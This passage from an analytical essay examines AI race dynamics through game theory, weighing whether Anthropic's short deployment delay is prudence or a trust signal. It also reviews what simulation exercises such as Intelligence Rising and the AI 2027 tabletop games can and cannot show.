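A company that holds back while its rivals race appears to fit neither game, but Anthropic's delay reduces its chance of winning too little to support a strong conclusion. In RAND's example, coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so each percentage point off a developer's chance of winning lowers its expected payoff by 0.08. If the delay lowers Anthropic's chance by one point, it is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm by more than 0.08. A halt that lowered the chance by 20 points would have to reduce the expected harm by more than 1.6. A company could sensibly accept the delay and reject the halt, and Amodei's opposition to a lone American pause suggests that he reasons in much the same way.

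Anthropic also gets some private benefit from the delay. Better security protects its models from theft, and a company whose next model misbehaved would lose customers. To that extent, the delay is ordinary prudence, which a company might choose even in a prisoner's dilemma.

The delay could also be a signal meant to win rivals' trust, which cooperation in a stag hunt depends on. It would persuade them only if a company that meant to race would not have delayed, and such a company could easily spare two or three days. A longer delay would be more convincing but also riskier if nobody followed. In Gan's simulations, even a year-long pause by the leader alone helped much only if the danger ended once the first country had finished. Outside evaluators could make a short delay more informative by confirming that Anthropic had stopped the work it said it had stopped.

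### Simulation games

No government has yet had to choose between racing to superintelligence and accepting a serious offer to stop, so researchers have simulated that choice. The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and leading AI companies. Over several rounds, they decide what to develop, how much to spend on safety and whom to work with, while facilitators judge the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years.

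In the games, players often raced, which was destabilising. They also repeatedly negotiated international agreements, but these frequently came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, companies' interests diverged from their governments', and sudden crises could change the course of a game. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

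Players who keep trying to reach agreements, and keep doubting them, behave much like players in a stag hunt, but players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who fear retaliation could behave the same way. The game's designers also chose the rules, including how dangerous advanced AI would be and how much a winner would gain. If reckless development often ends in disaster in the game, players will learn to cooperate, whether or not the real danger is as great.

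The evidence also consists of facilitators' observations, without a controlled comparison between different sets of rules. The players weren't heads of government, and trusting the wrong team put no real country at risk, which probably makes cooperation easier than it would be in reality. On the other hand, everyone knows that the game will end that day, which weakens the threat of later punishment and may encourage teams to rush ahead near the end.

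Other exercises share these limits. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop games while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*, and its forecasters supplied the games' assumptions. Researchers could learn more by running the same game many times, changing only one payoff, such as the harm from losing control, and recording when players stopped racing. If players still raced when they could verify each other's restraint, distrust alone would not explain the racing.
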